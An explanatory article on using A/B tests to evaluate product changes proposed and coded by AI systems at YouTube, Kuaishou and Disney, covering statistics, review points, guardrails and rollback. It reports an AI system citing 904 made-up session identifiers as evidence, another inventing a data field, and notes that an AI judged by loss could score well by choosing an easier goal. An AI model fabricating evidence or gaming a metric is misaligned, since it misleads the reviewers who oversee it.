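# Using A/B tests to check product changes proposed by AI, and the harm such tests miss

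## What an A/B test measures and why it is used on AI proposals

An A/B test, or online controlled experiment, compares two versions of a live product by using software to assign users to one or the other at random. The users who get the changed version are the treatment group, and those who keep the old one are the control group. Companies use the comparison to decide whether to keep a change. A/B tests resemble randomised drug trials and are very common. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) describes large technology firms that run hundreds of experiments a day on millions of users.

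For most of that history, people thought up the changes. AI systems now propose some of them and often write the code as well. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system at YouTube, built on Google's Gemini models. The system drafts changes to the software that picks videos for each viewer, trains the changed versions and tests the most promising ones on real viewers.

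An imaginary app has 1,000,000 weekly users, 5% of whom buy something in a given week. An AI system proposes a new start screen and supplies the code for it. The company wants to know whether more people will buy if it switches to the new screen.

### Why the assignment has to be random

If the company gave everyone the new screen and compared this week's purchases with last week's, a payday or holiday in only one of those weeks could distort the result. If it instead let users choose whether to switch and compared those who did with those who didn't, the error would be harder to notice. People who try new things in an app are probably its heaviest users, and they may well buy more whichever screen they see.

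*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), gives an example from Microsoft of how correlation can be mistaken for cause. Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more crashes and are also more loyal, not because crashes make customers loyal.

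Random assignment removes this kind of confusion. Typically the software runs each user's identifier through a scrambling function and uses the result to pick a version. A user then gets the same version on every visit, and no fact about the user influences the choice. Both groups end up with nearly equal proportions of heavy users, bargain hunters and people with slow phones, and of kinds of people nobody at the company has thought of. Both groups also use the product during the same week. If their purchases differ, the cause is either the new screen or random noise, and *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes this as the method's key benefit. The statistics of an A/B test are mostly used to estimate how large a difference noise alone could produce.

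### From a difference to a decision

Each user has, in principle, two outcomes: what he or she would do with the new screen and what he or she would do with the old one. Write the first as Yᵢ(1) and the second as Yᵢ(0) for user i, with 1 for buying and 0 for not buying. Over N users, the average effect of the new screen is

average effect = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Each user sees only one of the screens, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Analysts therefore estimate the average effect by subtracting the control group's mean from the treatment group's, as Larsen and colleagues describe.

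Suppose the app splits its users evenly into two groups of 500,000. In the control group, 25,000 users (5.00%) buy something, compared with 25,500 (5.10%) in the treatment group. The estimated average effect is an increase of 0.10 percentage points, or 2% relative to the control group's rate.

A different random split would have put different people in each group and produced a slightly different estimate. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation, defined as the standard deviation of the estimate over many imagined repetitions of the test. For two groups of n users each, it equals σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% rate, σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. With 500,000 users in each group, the standard error is about 0.044 percentage points.

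A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 0.01 to about 0.19 percentage points. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. The app's result is therefore compatible with a negligible gain or one nearly twice as large as the estimate. Intervals in real tests are often wider. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, tested shopping-recommendation strategies on 10% of live traffic against a control group of the same size. After 14 days, one strategy designed by human experts showed a 2.7% gain in the value of goods sold, with an interval from −0.22% to 5.58%. Because this interval includes zero and some negative values, the strategy may have had no effect on sales or slightly reduced them.

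The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the change has no effect. The app's difference of 0.10 points is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.02. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. People very often misread the 0.02 as a 2% chance that the new screen has no effect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found versions of this mistake in a testing-software vendor's documentation and in books about A/B testing. Calculating the chance that the screen has no effect also requires knowing how often such proposals work.

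*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. The usual aim is 80%. If the new screen raised the share of buyers by 0.10 points, the app's test would give a significant result only about 63% of the time. In the other 37% of such tests, the company would miss an improvement that would bring around 1,000 extra buyers a week after a full launch. Power rises with the number of users, but even an app with a million users can have too few to reach 80% for an effect this small.

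The company also has to choose what to count. The *target metric* is the quantity the change is meant to improve, here the share of users who buy. A *guardrail metric* is one that the change must not worsen beyond a stated margin, such as the number of crashes or the time the app takes to open. Without guardrails, a search engine team could raise revenue for a while by covering the page with ads. Microsoft's search engine Bing therefore weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as visits per user. The instructions for YouTube's AI system likewise list the metrics to raise, in order of importance, and limit how far another metric may rise, for instance by no more than 1%.

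A company should write down both kinds of metric and the length of the test before the test starts, because if it picks its metric after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that improved. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) make this advance record a condition for launch decisions at Meta, where they run an AI agent that helps staff analyse experiments.

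### Why a team would not just read the proposal

People who build products, including very experienced ones, are bad at telling which changes will work. This is the reason to run an A/B test even on a start screen, although the test takes a lot of work and a designer could look at the proposal, read the AI's explanation and decide in an afternoon.

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening the title line of ads by joining it to the first line of text below. The idea sat in the backlog for more than six months because nobody thought much of it. When a developer tried it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant damage to the main measures of user experience. Bing also overestimated an idea. It spent more than $25 million over about two years on search results from Facebook and Twitter, then gave up after seeing no significant movement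 in its key metrics. Both stories come from *Introduction and Motivation*, which was written by people who have run experimentation at large technology companies and are naturally drawn to such stories. The success rates that Kohavi and colleagues collected are better evidence because they also cover ordinary ideas.

| Company or source | Share of ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
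| Avinash Kaushik, author of a 2006 primer on testing | 20% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

Kohavi and colleagues call these ballpark estimates, and they were produced in different ways. Microsoft's figure is the share of tested ideas that improved the metric they were meant to improve. Kaushik's comes from a remark in his primer that people are wrong about what customers want 80% of the time, which is closer to an experienced person's impression than to a count. The low figures for Bing and Google come from products that large teams had already tuned for years, where the easy gains had already been made, so a newer app might have a higher success rate.

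Still, the numbers all support the same conclusion, including a recent one from Spotify. Its *What is a Win Rate?*, last updated in July 2026, reports that about 12% of the company's experiments show a statistically significant gain on the main metric. This differs slightly from the share of ideas that truly work, because it includes some ineffective ideas that appeared to work by chance and leaves out real improvements too small for the test to detect. Many changes in the other 88% have no measurable effect, rather than a harmful one. Spotify still counts many of those tests as useful, and its *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64% of the company's experiments yield enough valid information to inform a product decision.

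People can predict the results of A/B tests, on average, somewhat better than chance. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* analysed 70,149 guesses about which of two versions had won a real A/B test, and about 59% were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy ranged from about 13% to 94% between tests, so on some tests most guesses were wrong. In *A/B Testing Throwdown*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer say they believe that people with enough experience can predict the outcome for certain familiar patterns, and they invite other practitioners to register predictions to check this. That seems plausible for a layout that many shops have already tried. Experience helps less with unfamiliar changes, which are part of the reason for using an AI system to generate proposals.

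The table describes human ideas, and there is little reason to assume that AI proposals succeed more often. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve recommendation software, attributes low success rates to setups in which a language model freely decides what to try next. The paper offers a remedy for this problem, so its diagnosis is not impartial, but it is consistent with the results for human ideas. AI also increases the number of changes to test. Spotify requires guardrail metrics in its tests and argues on its product blog that catching small regressions matters more now that AI-assisted teams can attempt more changes per quarter.

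A company can also score a proposal on past data without showing it to users, as the YouTube system does with every candidate. But Wang and colleagues warn that a model may improve on such a score while making viewers less satisfied, so the final decision is based on live metrics.

### Judging a proposal by its outcome or by its reasoning

Another reason to test AI proposals in particular is that a reviewer can measure a change's effect without following the AI's reasoning. Suppose the AI justifies the new start screen with an analysis of millions of past sessions and two hundred lines of code. The reviewer may lack the time or skill to follow this justification, and it may not accurately explain why the screen works, if it does. The reviewer can still count how many people in each group bought something.

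In *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, distinguish two ways to supervise an AI system. One can adjust it according to how well its final results turn out (outcome-based supervision), or break the task into steps that a human understands and check those steps (process-based supervision). Engineers relied on process when they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch, since no one had watched a similar telescope unfold in space, but the plan and the parts made sense. Under outcome-based supervision, an AI that advises on business decisions such as product launches learns from business returns and favours whatever looks good in hindsight. Under process-based supervision, it imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation. The two can also be combined, for example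 by having a human shortlist sensible options and a predictor of long-term results pick one.

An A/B test judges a product change by its outcome. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote about training and building AI systems, which is not quite the same as choosing among finished proposals, but the difference is smaller when the system making the proposals receives the test results. The YouTube system, for example, keeps a journal of past experiments and their live results and uses it to make the next round of proposals.

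Ought favors supervising a system's process over its outcomes, for two reasons. For long-range tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, outcomes arrive too late or not at all. And a capable system that people reward for a measured outcome will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without achieving what they wanted, because the available measures do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. But process supervision would rely on experts' foresight, and product experts have a poor record of predicting which changes will work. For a start screen, the case for judging by outcomes looks strong, because results arrive within days and the company can restore the old screen if the week goes badly. It would be reckless to treat aircraft control software the same way. Reading the proposal is worthwhile in either case. For example, a reviewer may notice that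 the new screen hides the "cancel order" button, a harm that would look like an improvement in the purchase figures.

An A/B test measures only average differences in recorded outcomes, among the users assigned, during the test. The app's 500 extra buyers could be 500 people who bought because of the new screen, or 5,500 people it persuaded to buy minus 5,000 it put off. The two group averages would be the same in either case. The log records purchases but not whether the buyer understood the price. Customers who come to regret the purchase and leave a month later still count toward the 5.10% in that week's data. The calculation also assumes that one user's screen doesn't affect what another user buys, which would be false if, for example, the new screen helped its users buy discounted items before the control group could reach them.

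## How an AI system's proposals are put to a live test

An AI system (the *proposing system*) suggests a change and writes the code. Software scores the change on past data, and people may review it. Some live users then get the changed version for a few days, and the company decides whether to keep the change. The result goes into a record that the AI consults for its next proposals. Companies follow much the same sequence but involve people at different steps.

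The examples here all come from recommendation software, which chooses the videos or products each user sees. One is YouTube's system, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published several others. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou system that works on the company's main video feed and one of its commercial services. The system in *A/B Agent* tunes Kuaishou's shopping recommendations. In *AURA*, Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky (2026) present a more cautious system that they built at the Walt Disney Company for two streaming platforms.

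### Proposing a change

YouTube splits the work between two programs. The *offline agent* runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the finished ones. The *online agent* runs once a day and decides which candidates go to live viewers. Wang and colleagues call these the fast loop and the slow loop. The speeds differ because the system can train a changed model and score it on past data within hours, but viewers' reactions take days or weeks to show. Both agents use the system's *experiment journal*, which records offline scores alongside live results, so the offline agent can avoid directions that scored well on past data but did poorly with viewers.

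Each YouTube proposal contains a short explanation and only the changes to the current configuration. A typical proposal changes about ten lines of a model definition that is about a thousand lines long. When the AI model had to write out the whole configuration instead, it often left out necessary settings or made syntax errors. Without further instructions, it proposed small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, so the prompt now specifies a fixed number of bolder proposals alongside the refinements.

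AgentX first writes down the limits of the task, including the goal, forbidden changes and known guardrails. It then produces up to five ideas at a time, drawing on reviews of earlier launches, documentation of Kuaishou's code, data analysis and research papers. It marks each idea as ready to build, needing a further check, or dependent on technology Kuaishou doesn't have yet.

AURA first looks for failures by having language models read the records of viewing sessions and judge whether the recommendations suited the viewer. In one run on a family-oriented platform, the models judged the recommendations unsuitable in 18,901 of 96,801 sessions. Other models then sort the failures into categories, look for a likely cause in the code and suggest a fix. Unlike YouTube's proposals, which start from a metric the company wants to raise, AURA's start from a problem that particular viewers had.

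### Writing code that starts switched off

AI-written code can look right and still fail without any error message. AgentX once invented a data field with a plausible name, and the resulting code would have read invalid data while serving real users. AgentX must now look up every field before using it. It also wrote a new scoring rule without connecting it to the software that serves users. Because such a rule does nothing, an A/B test would find no effect, and the company might wrongly conclude that the idea was useless.

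Every new feature that AgentX writes sits behind a switch that is off by default, so adding the code to the product changes nothing for users until the test turns the switch on for the treatment group. For trial runs, AgentX forces the switch on in a separate debugging copy of the code, which never goes to users.

Kuaishou also keeps a *parameter whitelist*, a list of the settings that the system may change. The list excludes the controls that schedule and run the service. The whitelist works even when nobody has understood the AI's reasoning, because it blocks changes to any other setting, however good the argument for them. But a permitted change can still be bad for users. For example, changing how strongly the feed favours viral videos may be safe for the servers but make the feed worse.

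### Screening on past data

Live tests take time and require users, so companies first try to discard weak candidates using past data. For changes to how a model learns or how its parts fit together, YouTube's system compares the *loss*, a measure of the error in the model's predictions. Loss is misleading when the AI changes the *reward*, the definition of a good recommendation that the model learns from. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that only has to predict clicks will have a lower loss than one that has to predict clicks and satisfaction, because the task is easier. An AI judged by loss alone could therefore score well by picking an easier goal. For reward changes, the system instead uses measures such as how well the model's predictions match the videos that people then watch for a long time.

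In one case the YouTube system had no offline score, so it adjusted four numbers in the reward using only live results. Within two weeks it found a combination that improved both main metrics, which engineers had tried to do for months without success. The system tested every combination on viewers, including the ones it rejected.

The shopping system uses five language-model judges to rate each strategy on qualities such as technical soundness and supporting evidence. It removes any strategy that breaks guardrail constraints, regardless of its rating. To check whether such ratings predict live results, *A/B Agent* compared an independent model's overall scores with the results of live tests and found a correlation of 0.67. The scores therefore account for a little under half of the variation in results, so they are useful for choosing what to test but a poor substitute for live testing.

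Offline screening stopped two of AURA's proposals before they reached a live test. On the general-audience platform, the most common failure was recommending the wrong genre, and AURA suggested two plausible changes to the ranking model. Neither improved the ranking in the 1,911 affected sessions, and the overall metrics stayed within about 0.1% of the existing model's. Kim and colleagues consider ruling out these changes the most useful thing AURA did in its first application, because an engineer would have tried the same two fixes first. Offline screening can also reject a change that would have worked, because past data contain no reactions to recommendations that the old system never showed.

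AgentX's results show how many ideas are lost at each stage. Over three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas.

| Stage | Ideas remaining | Lost since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 374 | – |
| Passed validation | 106 | 268 |
| Coded and put to a live test | 100 | 6 |
| Good enough for a full launch | 10 | 90 |

Most of the 268 rejections had little to do with the quality of the idea. In 64.7% of them, another experiment was already using the setting the idea would have changed. Another 14.5% needed data that the live system didn't have. *AgentX* attributes only 1.2%, or about three ideas, to a weak hypothesis, a likely guardrail problem or a probable lack of effect. That figure is somewhat misleading because each rejected idea received only one reason, chosen in a fixed order of priority with weakness near the end, so an idea that was both weak and blocked by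 another experiment counted as blocked.

Kuaishou mainly learned from the early stages whether it could run a test, and had to run the live test to learn whether the idea was any good. Ten successes out of 100 live tests is close to the success rates for human ideas at Booking.com or Netflix. It also means that Kuaishou would not launch nine out of ten of the changes it showed to a treatment group.

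### Where people check the change

YouTube's system requires people at two points. An engineer gives the offline agent an initial research idea, and an engineer reviews the metrics collected by the online agent at the end. As described, the process doesn't require anyone to read a change before viewers receive it. The other systems involve people at different points.

| System | Before the live test | Starting the live test | After the live test |
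|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's system | Engineers supply an initial idea | The AI assigns viewers | Engineers review the metrics |
| AgentX | Reviewers approve or reject ideas before coding | A person creates the test and the AI fills in the settings | The AI gives a verdict and people review guardrail breaches |
| A/B Agent | Experts check for risks to the system | The strategy goes live after that check | The AI compares results and picks the next strategy |
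| AURA | An engineer reviews the code | Engineers run the test themselves | Engineers decide |

An early review would achieve little for much of what YouTube's system changes, because few engineers could predict how viewers will respond to a new training method. Early review is more useful for reward changes, which alter what the service promotes. For example, YouTube launched a reward change that added a signal for whether a viewer is actively engaging with the site. An engineer could consider whether the site should promote videos on that basis before any test is run.

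The experts who check Kuaishou's shopping strategies only stop those that endanger the system; they don't edit strategies or judge their benefits. If a strategy misled shoppers without putting the software at risk, it is unclear whether anyone would be responsible for stopping it.

AURA's AI can read the data but not alter it, and it works on an isolated copy of the code. An engineer then accepts or dismisses each change it submits. Kim and colleagues regard this review as a safety mechanism because a named engineer is responsible for every change that ships and has to answer for it if it breaks the product. But reviewers can only catch what they can check. In an early run, AURA supported its findings with 904 made-up session identifiers, which looked plausible because it had attached the names of real video collections to them. Software now deletes any identifier that isn't in the original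 data. Engineers came to trust the findings more because they could compare them with the raw sessions than because of the AI's written explanations.

Careful review is harder to maintain as the number of proposals grows. Wang and colleagues give these rough orders of magnitude for YouTube:

| | Engineers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per week | 1 to 10 | 100 |
| Engineers' time per experiment | 1 to 10 hours a week | 0 hours a week |

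The table doesn't separate live tests from experiments on past data. Its zero also leaves out the time engineers spend reading the results at the end. If one engineer with a 40-hour week reviewed all 100 experiments, he or she would have 24 minutes for each. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, a small fraction of an engineer's salary, so for a company that wants more experiments, adding proposals is much cheaper than adding reviewers.

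### Assigning live users

A large service runs many A/B tests at once, and two tests of the same setting would spoil each other's results. Kuaishou therefore divides its users into numbered buckets, and AgentX uses only those that no other experiment occupies. When it has a choice, it compares how the groups behaved before the test and picks those that differ least. It can assign people by account or by device. Where only some users log in, it uses the account if there is one and the device otherwise, so that a logged-in user keeps the same version on a phone and a tablet.

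Conflicts over settings caused almost two thirds of AgentX's rejections, so its developers want it to check for them before it generates ideas. YouTube's online agent ranks candidates because testing capacity is scarce. Each day it reads the journal, lists the most promising candidates, starts live tests of those new to the list and ends tests of those that have dropped off it.

The online agent applies YouTube's guardrail, the 1% cap on one metric, during this ranking. The cap is only a line in the agent's prompt, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate program that blocks a candidate over the limit. The journal has no live data on that metric for a new candidate, so the model must predict it from earlier experiments. If it wrongly predicts that a candidate will stay within the cap, viewers get the change, and the mistake shows up only in the live results.

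### The verdict

AgentX gives each test one of three verdicts: KEEP, EXTEND or DISCARD. For a KEEP, the target metric must improve by at least a set minimum, the improvement must be statistically significant, and any damage to other metrics must be acceptable. The system bases these verdicts on complete daily figures and monitors live figures only for signs of malfunction. If some data are missing, it shortens or moves the period it analyses.

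The most debatable part of the design is how much damage to accept. AgentX combines several business objectives into one weighted score, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Under a strict veto, by contrast, a change fails if any guardrail metric worsens beyond its margin. AgentX blocks a change automatically only when a decline is severe. If the decline is moderate, a person reviews the change and can let it through as an exception if the gain is large enough.

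The argument for this rule is that guardrail metrics are noisy. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent guardrails and rejects any change that shows a significant decline in one of them. With the usual 5% threshold, a change that has no effect has a 2.5% chance of showing such a decline on any given guardrail. The chance that it shows at least one, and is therefore rejected, is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. *AgentX* gives fewer false alarms as a reason for its composite score.

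But the rule also lets through changes that do harm. Suppose the app with the new start screen allows complaints to rise by at most 2%, and the screen raises purchases by 6% and complaints by 3%. A strict veto would reject the screen. Under AgentX's rule, the extra purchases could outweigh the complaints in the combined score, and a reviewer could approve the launch. The people with complaints would gain nothing from other people's purchases. After five such launches in a row, complaints would be up by about 16%, although no single launch had caused a severe decline. A company could prevent this by also limiting the total change over a year.

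The result then depends on the weights, which determine how many purchases make up for one complaint. *AgentX* doesn't give them in its description of the score. Kuaishou does keep a strict veto for tests that cover both of its apps, where a guardrail breach on either one rules out a KEEP.

*A/B Agent* states its trade-off as a formula. After each test, the shopping system calculates a utility U:

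U = Σ wⱼ ρⱼ Δyⱼ − λ × Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖ Δyₖ)

The first sum covers the core metrics, such as sales, and the second covers the guardrails. Δy is the measured change in a metric, where positive means improvement, and w is the metric's importance. The factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks uncertain measurements towards zero. A guardrail affects the score only if it declines, which lowers the score in proportion to the decline, and λ sets how heavily declines count.

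Suppose one start screen raises purchases by 4% but lowers repeat visits by 1%, while another raises purchases by 2.5% and lowers nothing. Let every w and ρ equal 1. With λ = 1, the first screen scores 4 − 1 = 3, which is higher than the second screen's 2.5. With λ = 2, the first screen scores 4 − 2 = 2, which is lower. Whoever chooses λ therefore decides how large a drop in repeat visits the company will accept for more purchases.

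The factor ρ is meant to stop the system from reacting to noise, but it also discounts harm that the test measured badly. If the fall in repeat visits has a ρ of 0.3, the penalty at λ = 2 drops from 2 to 0.6, and the first screen wins again with 3.4. In practice, guardrail results are often uncertain. Under the first strategy that the shopping system tested, sales from live streams fell by 1.2%, with an interval from −2.60% to 0.11%. The fall could be noise, or the true loss could be twice the estimate. A more cautious formula would base the penalty on the lower end of the interval.

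### Recording the result for the next round

The verdict and its explanation go into the record, whether the change succeeded or not. Wang and colleagues measured how much the record helps by giving different versions of YouTube's offline agent the same task, with six runs of 70 ideas each. The version that saw no history produced the worst results of the seven, slightly worse even than a smaller Gemini model with the full history. The results were scores on past data, so they don't show how much the record improves live results.

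In one project, AgentX used the result of a live test to revise its proposal. It first suggested favouring videos that people share, save or replay after watching. In the first test, average watch time per user rose by 0.034%, too little to distinguish from noise, while device usage among 18-to-30-year-olds fell by 0.032%. AgentX concluded that the change was promoting clickbait along with good videos. It then proposed a version that ignored weak share, save and replay signals and adjusted the influence of the rest to how active each user was. In the second test, watch time rose by 0.071% and guardrail metrics stayed stable. AgentX recorded the lesson for later use.

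The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The system based its diagnosis partly on very small movements that could have been noise, and *AgentX* gives no confidence intervals for either test. The second version may have done better for the recorded reason, for another reason, or by luck. The lesson will shape later proposals even if it is wrong.

Recording failures carries a similar risk. AgentX classifies each failure by its cause, the kind of user affected and the part of the system that changed, and then treats similar ideas as risky. If the idea was bad, this avoids using live traffic to test more like it. But a test can also miss a real improvement, and the app's test of its start screen would do so more than a third of the time. The record may then lead the AI to avoid a good idea until someone questions the entry.

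### The results that companies report

Wang and colleagues list seven improvements that the AI system found for YouTube's watch page. Four raised a site-wide metric, which the paper doesn't name, by 0.05% or 0.06%. Gains this small are detectable only because YouTube has so many viewers. The other three had no significant effect on the metric, but two of those were meant to speed up training, which became eight times faster overall. On average, the AI's improvements did better than 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand over six months, as measured by the site-wide metric, and better than 73% as measured by a metric for the watch page.

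Those percentages compare only the changes that succeeded. If the AI ran ten times as many experiments, its launches might look better because they were chosen from a much larger pool, even if its typical proposal was worse than an engineer's.

*AgentX* reports that 2.7% of the AI's ideas led to a change worth launching, compared with 5.1% for an engineer working in the traditional way. Each copy of the system made up for this by running about 12 experiments at a time, while an engineer ran 1.5, and in an average week it added 3.7 times as much to the time people spend in the app. Each launch had a smaller effect, however. Eight launches on the main feed raised app time by 0.561% in total, or about 0.07% each, while the engineer's figures work out to about 0.21% per launch.

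It is uncertain whether the shopping system outperforms human experts. Its fifth strategy raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% after eight days of tuning, with an interval from 2.38% to 7.27%. The experts' strategy raised it by 2.7%, with the wide interval already mentioned. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has an interval of roughly −1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, so the two strategies may be equally good. *A/B Agent* also reports gains on all four guardrail metrics, but all four intervals include zero. Sales from live streams, for example, could have fallen by 0.4%. The final strategy ran for only two days, which left little data for detecting a small decline.

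Employees of the companies concerned helped write all of these papers, and no outside group has checked the live results. *RecHarness*, another paper from Kuaishou, reports that one selected candidate raised advertising revenue by 0.534% in a seven-day test, but it gives no confidence interval or guardrail results. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of systems they tried and abandoned. Some of the papers do include unflattering results, such as AgentX's lower success rate per idea and AURA's two failed fixes. These are easier to believe than the gains because the companies had no reason to invent them.

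## Gradual exposure, early stopping and rollback

A company that tests as many AI-written changes as Kuaishou does should expect some to harm the users who get them. It can limit the damage by showing each change to a few users first and turning it off as soon as something goes wrong.

The feature switch that keeps new code off until a test starts also allows a quick *rollback*, in which staff return everyone to the old version by changing one setting. Without a switch, the company would have to build and distribute another version of the app, and some people take weeks to install updates.

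### Starting with few users

Suppose the new start screen places an unwanted order for 1 in 1,000 exposed users each day. If the company launches it to all 1,000,000 users and notices the problem after a week, it will have placed 7,000 unwanted orders. If the company shows it to 1% of users and stops after a day, it will have placed 10. The smaller group reduces the harm by a factor of 100, and stopping sooner reduces it by a factor of 7.

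If nothing goes wrong, the company raises the share in steps (a *ramp-up*), for example from 1% to 10% to 50%, and checks the results at each step. If each step lasts a day and someone discovers the unwanted orders at the end of the third, there will have been 10 + 100 + 500 = 610 of them. *AgentX* describes a simple version, in which the system makes a small first release, waits for a minimum period before moving to full traffic, and halts if monitoring detects instability. That would catch a screen that crashes, but might not catch unwanted orders, because the servers process them like any others.

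Harm is harder to detect in a small group. Suppose 1% of users complain on any given day whichever screen they have, and every unwanted order leads to one more complaint. On the first day, the company can expect about 100 complaints from a control group of 10,000 users and 110 from a treatment group of the same size. The standard error of the difference is about 14 complaints, so an ordinary significance test would flag the problem only about one time in ten. Using all 990,000 other users as the control group would raise the chance to about one in six. With 500,000 users in each group, the test would almost certainly flag the problem on the first day, but the new screen would have harmed 500 people.

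The company could also keep the share at 1% and wait. If complaints on different days are independent, it would need about 16 days to reach 80% power, and by then the screen would have harmed about 160 people. At 10% it would need less than two days, but the screen would still harm about 160 people, because the evidence and the harm both grow with the number of users exposed. A small first release therefore doesn't protect many people from a fault that staff can detect only through statistics. It helps most with faults that are obvious once they occur, such as an error message that the old version never produced. Ten such messages would stand out on the first day, and few people would be exposed while staff worked out what to do.

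### Why daily looks mislead

An ordinary significance test assumes that the team looks at the results once, at a time chosen in advance. Its 5% error rate is the chance that a change with no effect produces a significant result at that one look. If the team checks every day and stops the test early at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false positive, which raises the overall error rate above 5%.

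Five independent looks would produce at least one false positive with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Daily looks aren't independent, because Friday's total includes Monday's data, so the chance for five equally spaced looks is lower, at about 14%. Simulated A/B tests in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* had false positive rates above 8% with two looks and about 11% with four. The rate keeps rising with more looks, and Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who never stops checking is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when both groups have the same version.

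A team that stops a test at the first significant result may report an effect that doesn't exist. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) includes a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 participants, one had 45 successes and the other 29, a difference of 11 percentage points (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 successes, but the groups were much larger, so the difference was only 4.5 points (p = 0.212).

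### A test that allows constant watching

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh developed a test that people can check as often as they like. All three worked for or advised Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software. A commercial testing platform adopted the method in 2015.

The test starts from a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed data if the change has a particular effect, divided by their probability if it has none. Nobody knows the size of the effect in advance, so the method averages this ratio over many possible effects. If it gives them weights that follow a bell curve around zero, the average for a test with many users is approximately

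Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp[τ²D² / (2V(V + τ²))]

Here D is the observed difference between the groups and V is the square of its standard error. The company sets τ to the typical size of the effects it expects. The software recalculates Λ as data arrive, and the team can declare a difference as soon as Λ reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate it accepts. For an error rate of 5%, Λ has to reach 20. The *always-valid p-value* is 1 divided by the highest Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never been above 1.

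This works because Λ behaves like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, as each new piece of data arrives, that the change has an effect. If the change has no effect, the bets are fair, so many such gamblers would still have $1 on average, whenever they chose to stop. If they all stopped on reaching $20 and more than 1 in 20 got there, the average would be above $1, which is impossible with fair bets. So when a change has no effect, Λ reaches 20 in at most 5% of tests, even if the team checks the result after each user.

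The earlier test of the start screen found a gain of 0.10 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.044 and an ordinary p-value of about 0.02. With τ set to 0.10 points, Λ is about 3.6. Unless Λ was higher at an earlier look, the always-valid p-value is 0.28, so the team couldn't yet declare a gain. With the same number of users, the team would need a difference of about 0.13 points, whereas an ordinary test requires about 0.09.

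This stricter standard can make tests longer. Johari and colleagues compared their sequential test with ordinary fixed-length tests, using data from more than 40,000 past experiments. Their test sometimes finished sooner, but it could also need two to three times as many users. That comparison favors the ordinary test because it assumes that the company correctly guessed the size of the effect when planning the test. When the guess was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test typically needed far fewer users. Errors in choosing τ matter less. In simulations, an error by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%.

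If a few scheduled looks at the results are enough, a company can use *group sequential boundaries*, a method from clinical trials that sets a threshold for each look. With five looks, the common Pocock rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 each time, as Ciolino and colleagues explain. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is very strict at first and less strict later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives its formula, in which the required difference, measured in standard errors, is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. With five looks, this works out to about 4.6 standard errors at the first and 2.0 at the last. In the simulated A/B tests, adding one early look under this rule raised the maximum number of users by only 0.4% to 3.8%. But a company that looks once a day can miss a serious fault for most of a day, so group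 sequential boundaries are better suited to confirming gains than to catching broken software.

### How Netflix detects faults

In a *canary test*, Netflix gives a new version of its app to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the existing version. Netflix's older canary tests used ordinary statistics, and developers kept checking the results early to catch problems. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) describe the method they developed at Netflix to allow repeated checks while limiting the risk of false alarms.

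One of the metrics is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. Lindon and his co-authors argue that the average delay is a poor guide to harm. A longer wait hardly matters to someone whose videos start almost immediately, but it may drive away someone whose videos already start slowly. The method therefore compares the whole range of delays in the two groups. It can detect an increase in very long waits even if the average hasn't changed.

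In one test, the system detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, and the new version never reached the rest of the users. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another test, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices. The delay metric can't show this, because a video that never starts has no delay. Netflix therefore also monitors how often videos start successfully, and the system detected a drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older tests would have taken 30 minutes or longer to find either problem.

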